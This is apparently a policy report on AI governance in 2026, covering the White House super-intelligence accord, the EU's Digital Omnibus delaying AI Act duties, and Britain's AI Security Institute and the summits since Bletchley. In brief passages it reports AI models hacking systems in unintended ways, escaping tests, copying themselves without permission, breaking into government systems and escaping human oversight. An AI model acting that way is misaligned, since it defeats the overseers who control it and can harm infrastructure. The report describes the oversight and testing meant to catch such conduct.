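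Trump responded by making a voluntary agreement with the companies. On 29 September 2026, the day he ordered agencies to use the term "super intelligence", he and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Two of them, Musk and Zuckerberg, had reportedly lobbied against the May draft. The other four were Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia, Google's Sundar Pichai and OpenAI president Greg Brockman. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with the NIST centre, did not sign.

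Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes at length the accord's four layers of control and audit. First, each company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, covering cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and makes sure that the models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Second, an internal team checks that these controls work and that problems are fixed. Third, an independent auditor or evaluator assesses the controls. Fourth, an independent committee of the board receives reports from the other three layers and makes sure that the company acts.

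The accord has the broadest safety content of any federal AI measure since Trump's return to office, but the least legal force. It covers training as well as release, names biological and chemical risks that the June order leaves out, and addresses models that misbehave without an attacker's help. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that it creates no regulatory requirements and that Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Each company finds its own auditor, and no government body checks the result. The companies promised to meet regularly to agree on standards, and accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense.

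The signatories disagreed about what they had signed. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks treated it as the companies' acceptance of responsibility. Huang gave the competitiveness argument for safety: "Safety is how trust is earned." Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

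Huang's argument gives companies a reason to run audits that customers can see, but less reason to report failures that would frighten customers away. In the summer of 2026, the useful information was about those failures. The Federal Trade Commission might bring a deception complaint against a company that promised audits and then skipped them, but only if it were willing to pursue a firm the president had praised.

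### The Super Intelligence Force

A few days after the accord, Trump announced on his social media site that a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, would build on the agreement. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) lists its four leaders: Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

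The force will coordinate the government's efforts so that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", and will protect Americans' interests. It will also handle relations with AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure. Its mandate therefore puts competitiveness first, and Trump's announcement gave it no testing duties. Its four leaders do not include the heads of NIST, CISA or the Treasury, or Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the two White House officials whom the June order names as advisers on covered models.

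By late 2026, at least three groups of officials had a role in overseeing frontier AI: the agencies named in the June order, the NIST centre with its agreements, and the new force. This overlap can protect a policy, because if one office closes, the others remain. It can also leave nobody clearly responsible when a developer reports that a model has escaped from a test.

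## The European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI

The European Union's AI Act is backed by fines and applies to AI companies that sell there, whereas the White House Accord binds its signatories only morally. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties were to begin in stages over the next three years. On 27 July 2026, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the largest group of duties, six days before they were due to begin. The European Commission, the EU's executive, had proposed the change as part of a programme to make European business more competitive.

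### What the AI Act requires

According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), the law regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPTs, by their capabilities. Systems fall into four tiers:

- banned practices, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour;
- high-risk systems, which carry heavy duties;
- systems that need only some openness, such as chatbots, which must make clear that they are machines;
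- everything else, such as spam filters, which the Act leaves almost alone.

The high-risk tier has two parts with different start dates. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, including hiring, credit scoring, exam marking and border control. Annex I lists EU safety laws for products such as lifts, toys and medical devices. AI in one of these products is high-risk if it is a safety component and the product law requires an outside assessment. In both parts, the provider (the company that puts the system on the market) must manage its risks, check the training data for bias, keep technical records, make human oversight possible and test for accuracy and security.

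Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties, which began in August 2025. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's 2023 order. Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce the risks of large-scale harm, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

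Competitiveness was part of the Act from the beginning. Its legal basis is the EU's power to harmonise the internal market. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, presents the law as both a response to risk and a way for Europe to lead globally.

### How competitiveness became the Commission's priority

The EU turned against parts of its AI Act under the same Commission president, Ursula von der Leyen, who was in office when the Act was adopted and won a second term in 2024. That September Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, delivered *The Future of European Competitiveness*, a report she had requested. Draghi traced much of Europe's productivity gap with the United States to its weak technology sector and called for €750–800 billion of extra investment a year. He also blamed regulation, counting about 100 EU laws on technology and more than 270 regulators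 active in digital networks.

The Commission turned his diagnosis into a work plan, the Competitiveness Compass, in January 2025. In it, the Commission promised to cut the administrative burden by at least 25 per cent for companies, and by at least 35 per cent for small and medium-sized firms.

In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw its 2022 proposal for an AI liability directive, saying that it saw no prospect of agreement. The directive would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to sue, by letting courts order companies to hand over evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the harm. The announcement came on the day of Vance's speech in Paris, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, denied that American pressure had played a part. Victims can still rely on a revised product liability directive,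 which applies to products sold after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. It covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not discrimination.

The Commission defended the AI Act itself for a few months longer. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, the chip equipment maker ASML and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. A Commission spokesman replied that there would be no pause or grace period. Draghi called for a pause in the high-risk rules in September, and in November the Commission proposed delaying them.

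### Harmonised standards and why they were late

The Commission's main argument for delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. The Act requires, for example, an "appropriate" level of accuracy without giving a number, and companies look to standards for what that means in practice. A harmonised standard is a European specification written at the Commission's request, and following it is voluntary. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains that once the Commission cites a standard in the Official Journal, a system developed in line with it is legally presumed to conform with the Act. A company that takes another route must prove that it complies. NIST's framework, which is also voluntary, gives a comparable advantage only where a legislature, such as that of Texas, has added one.

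A standard for the AI Act goes through these steps:

1. The Commission sends a request to CEN and CENELEC, two European bodies made up of national standards organisations.
2. Their joint AI committee writes a draft.
3. National members comment and vote on the draft in an "enquiry", and normally hold a second, formal vote.
4. CEN and CENELEC publish the standard.
5. The Commission checks it against the Act and, if it is satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains.

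The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, more than a year before the EU published the final Act, with a deadline of April 2025. It then had to issue a new request to match the finished law, with a deadline of August 2026, the month in which the main high-risk duties were to start. The drafters had no existing standard they could simply adopt. ISO 42001 mainly covers how an organisation runs its own AI work, whereas the Act is about harm to the people a system affects.

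In October 2025 the standards bodies decided that a draft with a positive enquiry result could skip the formal vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) called this exceptional and temporary, and said that comments from the enquiry would be held for the next version. This was faster, but companies will get a first edition with known faults.

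The late standards are a fair reason for some delay. A company that had to comply in August 2026 might have built its own testing process and then rebuilt it when the standard appeared. Many governments had also not yet appointed the authorities that would enforce the Act or the bodies that would inspect products.

The Act does not make the duties depend on standards, and it allowed the Commission to write "common specifications", which carry the same presumption of conformity, if standards came too late. The Commission chose to move the dates instead, which could reward delay, because companies help write the standards and some would prefer the rules never to start. There is no evidence that anyone stalled on purpose, and the mismatch between the standardisation request and the final Act explains much of the lost time.

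### From proposal to regulation

In EU usage, an omnibus is a law that amends several others at once. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), published on 19 November, presented its changes as targeted simplification that would strengthen competitiveness without lowering protection. The Commission estimated savings of €297 million to €433 million. Even the higher figure is less than 0.1 per cent of the extra yearly investment Draghi wanted, so the direct economic gain is small.

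The Commission did not write an impact assessment, arguing that the changes were technical and left no policy options to compare. That argument is hard to accept for the delay, since officials could have compared a shorter postponement, a longer one, and common specifications with no postponement.

Parliament and the Council, where member governments vote, both had to agree. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that they had expected a deal in late April 2026 but could not settle how the Act should treat the products in Annex I. They reached one on 7 May. Parliament adopted the text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June, according to Digital Policy Alert. Regulation 2026/1744 was published on 24 July (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026) and entered into force three days later.

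The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the final law, differs from the proposal in most of its main provisions.

| Provision | AI Act, 2024 | Proposal, November 2025 | Final text, July 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed high-risk uses | Duties from 2 August 2026 | Six months after the Commission finds standards or other support ready, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 | Delayed |
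| High-risk products | Duties from 2 August 2027 | Twelve months after the same finding, and by 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 | Delayed |
| Marking of AI-generated content by systems already on sale | From 2 August 2026 | From 2 February 2027 | From 2 December 2026 | Delayed |
| Machinery | Directly under the Act's high-risk rules | No change | Matching rules to go into machinery law | Loosened |
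| Meaning of "safety component" | Broad | No change | Leaves out AI used only for convenience or efficiency | Loosened |
| Firms just above the small-business limit | Same duties as large firms | Simpler paperwork, lower maximum fines | Same, but full fines for banned practices | Loosened |
| Staff knowledge of AI | Firms must ensure a sufficient level | Governments encourage it | Firms must support it, with no set level | Loosened |
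| Systems in a listed use that the provider judges not to be high-risk | Provider must register them | No registration | Registration with fewer details | Loosened |
| Sensitive personal data used to find bias | Providers of high-risk systems, if strictly necessary | Any provider or deployer, if necessary | Any provider or deployer, if strictly necessary | Loosened |
| Models with systemic risk | Evaluation, mitigation, incident reports, security | No change | No change | Untouched |
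| Sexual deepfakes and child abuse material | No specific ban | No ban | Banned from 2 December 2026 | Added |
| Supervision by the AI Office | Models, and developers' own systems built on them | More systems, with powers to be defined later | More systems, with powers set out in the law | Added |

### The delays

The final dates for high-risk systems are the latest the Commission's proposal would have allowed. The duties could have started sooner under that proposal if work on the standards had gone well, but companies would not have known when. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead. This gives companies certainty and removes any benefit from stalling the standards, but it means the full delay of sixteen months for listed uses and twelve for products.

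Part of the delay's effect is permanent. A high-risk system that is already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly, and the exemption covers every later unit of the same type and model. Moving the start date from August 2026 to December 2027 therefore adds sixteen months' worth of new systems to the exempt group. The exception is systems meant for public authorities, whose providers and users must comply by 2 August 2030.

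Member states also received an extra year, until August 2027, to set up regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out new AI under official supervision.

### What the final text loosened

The Commission's original proposal did not change how the Act treats machinery. Under the final text, the Act's high-risk duties will no longer apply directly to AI in products such as factory robots. Instead, the Commission must add matching requirements to EU machinery law, covering matters such as risk management, data, oversight and incident reporting, that take effect by 2 August 2028. If it does so on time and in full, the safety requirements will continue under a different law. If the Commission is late, robot makers will have no equivalent duties until it finishes.

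A new clause lets the Commission limit some of the Act's duties for other products as well, where existing product law gives equal or better protection. Its decisions are due by 2 August 2027. The recital explaining this clause is not in the opening position of either Parliament or the Council, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the negotiators' side-by-side table of the texts. The clause seems to have come out of the late dispute over Annex I.

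The narrower meaning of "safety component" will affect many ordinary products. For example, software that predicts where a lift will be called next has no safety function, unlike software that stops the lift when its doors jam, and it will fall outside the high-risk tier unless its failure could endanger someone. This matches the tier's purpose, although a manufacturer will usually be the first to judge whether a failure is dangerous.

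### The duties on the most capable models

The omnibus did not amend the articles on general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026, as planned. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a developer to reduce risks or withdraw the model, and fine the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. No American official has comparable powers under the federal testing agreements. Developers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

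The only related change is to the voluntary code of practice that developers can use to show they meet these duties. The Commission can still judge a code adequate, but it can no longer adopt a formal act making one generally valid across the EU. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the 2025 code, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

The omnibus probably spared these duties for two reasons. First, they were already in force, and the code of practice gave developers a way to comply, while high-risk providers were still waiting for standards. Second, the duties fall on a handful of mostly American developers, so cutting them would have saved few European firms any money. The Commission did not give this second reason, but it fits what the omnibus cut and what it left.

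### New bans and a stronger AI Office

Around the turn of 2026, users of xAI's chatbot, Grok, produced large numbers of sexualised images of women and children. The final text bans AI systems that make realistic sexual images, video or audio of an identifiable person without consent, and systems that make child sexual abuse material. The ban applies to a provider in two situations:

- the provider intends the system to make such material;
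- the system can foreseeably and repeatedly make it, and the provider has not taken reasonable measures to prevent this.

The second situation matters more, because it makes the provider of a general image generator responsible for its safeguards. The provider must also act on reported ways around them. A user is liable only if their purpose is to make such material. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, so there is little to report yet about enforcement.

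The AI Office, the Commission department that enforces the rules on general-purpose models, gained exclusive responsibility for AI in very large online platforms and search engines. It gained the same responsibility for systems that the developer of a general-purpose model, or another firm in the same group, builds on that model, with exceptions for areas such as banking, policing and critical infrastructure.

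Parliament and the Council wrote the office's powers into the law, although the Commission had wanted to define them later in a separate act. Officials can enter and seal premises, copy records, order access to a system and impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover. The Commission estimated that the new tasks would need 53 full-time staff, 15 of them moved from other work. The final text requires "adequate resources" without giving a number, so how much the office can do with its new powers will depend on later budgets. Until the duties for high-risk systems start, the office can use these powers mainly against banned practices and breaches of the transparency rules.

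### A maker of hiring software, before and after

Suppose a German company with 400 employees and a turnover of €100 million sells software that ranks job applicants. Annex III covers such software, and the omnibus left it on the list.

Under the 2024 Act, the company would have had to meet the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026. These required it to test whether the rankings disadvantaged women or older applicants, document how it had trained the system, give recruiters a way to override a ranking, and register the product in an EU database. It could have assessed its own compliance, since hiring systems need no outside inspector. The fine for a serious breach could have reached €15 million, because the limit for large firms is €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover, whichever is higher.

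Under the amended Act, the same duties start on 2 December 2027. The company is too large to be a small or medium-sized business under the EU's definition, but it counts as a "small mid-cap", a category for companies with fewer than 750 employees. It can therefore use a simplified form for its technical documents, and its maximum fine is the lower of the two figures, €3 million. It is already allowed to process data on applicants' ethnicity or health to look for bias, if no other data would do and it follows strict safeguards.

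The launch date could matter more than any of this. If the company releases a new version in January 2027 and never significantly changes its design, the high-risk duties will not apply to that version unless it is intended for public employers. Under the original timetable, the same version would have had to comply from its first day. Most software changes often, so the exemption may be short, but a company could delay improvements to keep it.

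Discrimination law and the EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, still protect an applicant whom the software ranks low. But until December 2027, or for longer if the version is exempt, the provider has no duty under the Act to look for bias before anyone complains. The Colorado legislature permanently removed a similar duty in May 2026. The Act has banned AI that infers emotions in the workplace since February 2025, and that ban remains in force. The Commission reads it to include job interviews.

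### Objections and replies

More than a hundred civil society groups and trade unions objected before the Commission published the proposal. Their open letter called the Commission's wider digital package, which also covers privacy law, the biggest rollback of digital fundamental rights in the EU's history. The EU's data protection authorities raised narrower objections in a joint opinion of 20 January 2026. They accepted the aim of simplification but particularly opposed ending registration for systems that providers themselves declare exempt, weakening the test for using sensitive data, and removing companies' duty to train staff.

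Parliament and the Council moved closer to the authorities' position on all three points. They kept registration, restored the words "strictly necessary", and kept a training duty on companies, though a weaker one. These reversals would have been less likely if the Commission could have changed the Act on its own.

In the memorandum attached to its proposal, the Commission responded to concerns about rights. It argued that the amendments would not alter the Act's effect on fundamental rights because they changed neither the range of systems covered nor the requirements on them. This was mostly true of the proposal's written duties, but the argument leaves out the people those duties would have protected during the delay, and the systems that will be exempt because companies launched them in that time. The Commission's claim is less true of the final law, which narrowed the definition of a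 safety component and moved machinery elsewhere.

Companies had asked for more time and got it. Clancy (2026), in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*, reported that banks were relieved, but that from August they would still have to tell customers when they were dealing with a chatbot.

Other critics thought the omnibus did too little. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argued that the Act overregulates and places excessive demands on high-risk systems, and that the changes were "more cosmetic than real". On this view, the omnibus only delayed the problem. Civil society groups and Raposo disagree about whether the Act should be lighter, but their criticisms are compatible, because the omnibus can leave applicants unprotected for sixteen months and still do nothing about the costs that companies will face afterwards.

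### Standards and the data omnibus by December 2026

The first standard was announced just after the argument over delay had ended. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) introduced a standard on quality management, the internal procedures a provider uses to keep its systems in line with the Act. The standards bodies had adopted it on 12 July, and the Commission's citation in the Official Journal took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. If a hiring software company follows the standard, its procedures are now presumed to comply with the Act. The presumption does not cover the accuracy of its rankings or the quality of its data, which fall under separate articles.

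Other standards are further behind. The draft cybersecurity standard reached the enquiry stage in May 2026, more than eight months after its scheduled date, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* lists publication for January 2027. The Commission must then assess the standard before citing it.

The standards bodies have also been criticised for how they work. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, pressed the Commission for more openness from the organisations that write the standards. Secrecy matters because a harmonised standard comes close to law in practice, since most companies will follow it, and the people it is meant to protect will rarely see who argued for which test.

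The Commission proposed a separate omnibus on data and privacy on the same day as the AI one. Wired-Gov's *EU simplification agenda* lists the laws it would amend, including the GDPR, the ePrivacy directive and the Data Act, and gives easier use of data for AI training as an example of the changes. The proposal would also create a single place to report cyber incidents and data breaches under several laws, according to the Romanian law firm bpv Grigorescu. The AI omnibus became law without these changes, and Regulation 2026/1744 does not amend the GDPR. The data omnibus had no August deadline to force a decision, and it would affect far more companies and citizens than the AI Act.

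### Whether easing saved the Act or began its erosion

The argument that competitiveness saved the Act is that, without the omnibus, the high-risk duties would have begun in August 2026 without a single cited standard and, in some countries, without an authority to enforce them. Companies would have had reason to ignore the law or campaign for its repeal. The omnibus met their strongest complaint while keeping those duties and every duty on the most capable models. It also let legislators add the new bans and the AI Office's powers to a bill that had a deadline. A safety bill with the same additions would have had no deadline to speed its passage.

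The argument that AI governance is eroding rests on precedent. The Commission ruled out a pause in July 2025, but a pause became law a year later. Machinery makers obtained their own arrangement, and other industries can now ask for the same. In December 2025 the Commission proposed similar treatment for medical devices, but Regulation 2026/1744 left them under the Act. The decisions due in August 2027 on duties that overlap with product law will give every affected industry another chance to lobby.

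The evidence so far favours the first argument for severe risks and the second for everyday ones. The duties closest to the concerns of AI safety researchers, on evaluations and serious incidents, began on time and now have an enforcer. The duties meant to protect job applicants, borrowers and patients, which cost European companies money, have yet to begin. Unlike Executive Order 14110, they cannot be revoked with a signature. But Parliament and the Council showed in 2026 that they can move a start date within eight months of a proposal. If the standards on data quality and accuracy are not in the Official Journal by mid-2027, companies could make the same case for delay again.

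## Britain's growth plan, its AI Security Institute and the summits since Bletchley

Britain has no equivalent of the EU's AI Act. Regulators for medicine, finance and other sectors apply their existing rules to AI, and a state body, the AI Security Institute, tests the most capable models if their developers agree. The Labour government elected in July 2024 promised a law on those models but had not introduced one by December 2026. It published a growth plan for AI within about six months of taking office, and the institute benefited from it.

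### The growth plan of January 2025

The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) has 50 recommendations, most about computing power, data, skills and the use of AI in public services. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, commissioned it from Matt Clifford, a technology investor who had helped prepare the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park.

Clifford cites an estimate that AI adoption could add £400 billion to the economy by 2030. He thinks Britain would make a much worse mistake by holding back if AI progress continues than by investing if it slows. Investment would still leave the country with useful computers and trained people, while holding back would leave decisions about AI to people in other countries. He wants Britain to be "an AI maker, not just an AI taker", with its own companies at the frontier. His comparison does not include an estimate of the harm that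 fast adoption might do.

Recommendations 23 to 29 concern regulation, safety testing and copyright. Clifford wanted the government to keep funding the institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, so that it could expand its research on testing, safety and society's resilience. He called it a growing source of international influence, which is a competitiveness argument for a safety body. He also wrote that it was "essential to act quickly" to explain how the government would regulate frontier models, and that any regulation should protect the trust the institute had built with developers.

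He wanted sector regulators to report every year on how they had enabled growth through AI, with measures such as how long they took to issue licences. If that didn't work, he wanted ministers to consider a central body that could license pilot products in spite of sector rules and take on the liability for them. Such a body could allow a product that the medicines regulator would have refused. The plan does not include a matching report on harm.

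In January 2026 the UK government counted 38 of its 50 AI commitments as met. Its progress report, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), lists five "growth zones" for data centres, £28.2 billion of investment in those zones and up to £500 million for a unit that backs British AI companies. The AI Security Institute received £240 million in the 2025 Spending Review. One fund to help regulators develop AI skills was worth £3.6 million.

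Progress was slowest on regulation. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *AI report card update* (2026) found that only half of the recommendations on it had been met, and Hersey's *In UK's plan for AI-fueled growth, real progress on regulation is hard* (2026) also found the least progress there. Much of the unfinished work, though, was meant to make regulators more permissive. The government had already paid for the institute's expansion, but it had only asked for evidence on a sandbox where companies could try products that current rules hold back. The count of 38 is the government's own and measures whether officials did what they had promised, so it can't show whether the plan made the country richer or AI safer.

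### From AI Safety Institute to AI Security Institute

Rishi Sunak, the Conservative prime minister, launched the institute at Bletchley in November 2023. It grew out of a government taskforce that had also looked for ways to use AI in public services. *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* (Markson, 2023) reported that the safety research went to the new body and the work on adoption stayed in the technology department. Labour kept the institute after winning the election.

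Kyle announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, used all three frames. It had growth in its title, dealt mainly with national security and crime, and quoted Kyle as saying that the institute's work "won't change".

| | As the AI Safety Institute | As the AI Security Institute |
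|---|---|---|
| Mission | Prevent surprise to Britain and humanity from rapid advances in AI | Give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, and develop and test ways to reduce them |
| Harms in its remit | From bias and misinformation to loss of control | Weapons, cyberattacks, serious crime and loss of control |
| Technical staff | 23 in early 2024 | More than 100 by January 2026 |
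| Funding | £100 million for the taskforce it grew out of | £240 million in the 2025 Spending Review |
| Testing | First tests before release, early 2024 | 30 frontier models tested by January 2026 |
| Parent department | Science, Innovation and Technology | Cabinet Office by late 2026 |
| Power to demand a model | None | None |

The two funding figures cover different periods, so they don't show how fast the budget grew. Even spread over four years, £240 million would come to £60 million a year, several times what Congress allowed the American testing centre for 2026.

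The clearest loss was the work on bias. Kyle told Parliament ten days later, in a written statement published as UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), that the new name reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on" and that its work didn't centre on bias or freedom of speech. That was a fair description of most of the institute's testing but less so of its original remit, since the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* had listed bias and misinformation among the harms it would explore. Kyle pointed to other programmes in his department that dealt with discrimination, such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge, but that scheme funds technical solutions and does not test frontier models.

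The institute's remit still includes loss of control, which the American centre's mandate leaves out. In the same statement, Kyle cited the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, on the possibility of risks "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. He said the institute would be critical to dealing with this.

The institute's research since then supports what Kyle said. In April 2025 it published RepliBench, a set of tests of the skills an AI agent would need to copy itself without permission. It also runs the Alignment Project, an international research programme on making AI systems act as their developers intend. Its work is still broader than the word "security" suggests, and includes a large study in *Science* of how AI models persuade people. On security, the institute found that recent open-weight models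 matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier, a gap that had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, objected to the new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory in its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*. It saw this as a move towards using frontier AI in defence, where flaws in the models could themselves endanger national security. The published research does not show that defence work has crowded out other work, but outsiders cannot see how staff time is divided between the two.

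### Why it kept so much safety work

One reason is that the institute never had to promote AI. The 2023 split left adoption to the department, and on the day of the renaming another unit, Sovereign AI, signed an agreement with Anthropic on using AI for growth. The American centre has to promote AI alongside its other work, since Lutnick gave it the task of resisting foreign rules he considered burdensome.

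The AI Security Institute survived a change of governing party in 2024 and Andy Burnham replacing Keir Starmer as Labour prime minister in 2026, without a statute to protect it. Politics also helped, because no incoming British government had campaigned against it, as Trump had against Biden's order. The institute also became more central to government. It is now part of the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the work of other departments, and in September 2026 Jade Leung became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the prime minister's AI taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

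The choice of "security" over "growth" or "innovation" probably mattered less than either of these factors. The American centre's 2025 mandate was also about national security, and the centre lost more than Britain's institute did.

The institute's weak point is its access to models, almost all of which belong to American companies. In September 2026 the White House asked the frontier developers to withhold new models from British testers until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Access returned after 17 days (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). Ministers had no legal power to stop this, because the institute depends on the developers' goodwill for access.

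Cavanaugh and Camilleri therefore want the institute to do more than test models before release. One of their ideas is for it to help build a British industry of firms that check AI systems, which the government thinks could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. These firms would give the institute commercial supporters at home, as advocates of the competitiveness frame hope. The idea would also end the separation that has served the institute well, because its staff would judge AI systems while trying to expand the market for checking them.

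### The summits from Bletchley to Delhi

Sunak's summit was the first of a series in which the word "safety" left the title almost immediately.

| Summit | Main signatories | Main promises |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU | Joint work on the risks of frontier AI; a scientific report; government testing of models, agreed with a smaller group |
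| AI Seoul Summit, May 2024 | Ten countries and the EU for the leaders' declaration; 16 companies for a separate set of commitments | Cooperation among safety institutes; company safety frameworks with risk thresholds |
| AI Action Summit, Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations, including China, but not the United States or Britain | Open, inclusive and sustainable AI |
| AI Impact Summit, Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries and organisations, including the United States, China and Britain | Wider access to AI and its benefits; voluntary sharing of tools |

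Seoul had the most safety content of the four, although its title no longer mentioned safety and its agenda had added innovation and inclusion. The companies promised to define the level at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they couldn't keep below it. They chose the levels themselves, and nobody could penalise them for breaking the promise. But the idea lasted. Several companies published frameworks of this kind, and the EU's code of practice for models with systemic risk now asks its signatories for one.

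The clearest break came at the Paris summit, where JD Vance said the AI future would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety" and that he had come to talk about opportunity. The United States refused to sign the declaration. Britain also refused, but gave a different reason. Its spokesman said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Three days after the summit ended, the British government renamed the institute but kept loss of control in its remit. It would have had little reason to keep it there if it wanted only to please Vance, although the timing has encouraged the view that Britain was following Washington.

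The United States resumed signing in Delhi, where the declaration committed governments to less. It dealt mainly with spreading the benefits of AI, especially to poorer countries, and left safety largely to voluntary cooperation. More governments signed than at Bletchley, but none agreed to limit what its companies could build.

The safety institutes' network, which grew out of an agreement at Seoul to cooperate on testing, has also replaced "safety" in its name with "measurement, evaluation and science". By January 2026 Britain chaired the network, a role its government presents as a way to shape global standards. The members still compare methods, which is useful, and the new name describes most of what they did before. But the name commits governments only to agreeing on how to run tests, which they can do without agreeing on what result should stop a release.

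The International AI Safety Report has kept both its purpose and the word "safety" in its title. Governments commissioned it at Bletchley, and a new version came out before each later summit: an interim one in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. It reviews the scientific evidence on risks and makes no policy recommendations, so a government can support it without having to act. That makes it easy to keep, but it still has some influence. Kyle relied on it when he explained what the renamed institute would do.

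### The promised law on frontier models

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. That July, the King's Speech, which sets out the government's planned laws, repeated the aim without naming a bill. The government's response to Clifford's plan in January 2025 went further, offering a consultation on frontier models that spring and a statutory footing for the institute, according to A&O Shearman's *Government announces new AI Opportunities Action Plan*. Neither followed, and a year later Hersey wrote that the government was not planning any dedicated AI law.

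Pressure rose again in the autumn of 2026, after AI agents broke into government systems abroad. More than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support Labour MP Alex Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence, and the government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, defended having no AI law by arguing that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, since it lacked the energy and data centres to build it and copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier model there. He would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, put this argument to a lawyer, John Buyers, who thought it overstated because a developer who trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the owners but is unlikely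 to have committed a crime. The argument also conflicts with the growth plan. Clifford wanted more data centres and looser copyright rules for AI training, so carrying out his plan would weaken the limits Narayan cited.

Narayan was more willing to legislate through security law. On 12 October he said the government would consider using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect hospitals, utilities and other essential services from AI systems that escape human oversight. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) also mentions reports of serious incidents and near misses. According to Smith's critical commentary, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026), within days ministers had tabled a new clause that would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. If Parliament passes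 it in that form, the cyber security bill could give the institute the kind of access that no AI bill has.

In November the cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published the fullest case for a law. *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps, including the lack of any power to obtain a model, make companies report incidents or stop a release. The MPs argued that a law would help growth because businesses and the public will not take up AI they don't trust, and recent incidents have damaged trust. Clifford had made a milder version of this argument when he wrote that clear rules give firms the confidence to invest.

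In the first week of December, the government said it would first seek international agreement through its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies (Business Quarter, 2026, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*). On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks go away (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). He opposed a legal requirement for independent testing of models before release. His main worry was that Britain would regulate and then lose access to the frontier models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could*). Officials also feared that a new regulator could lose the institute its early access to American systems.

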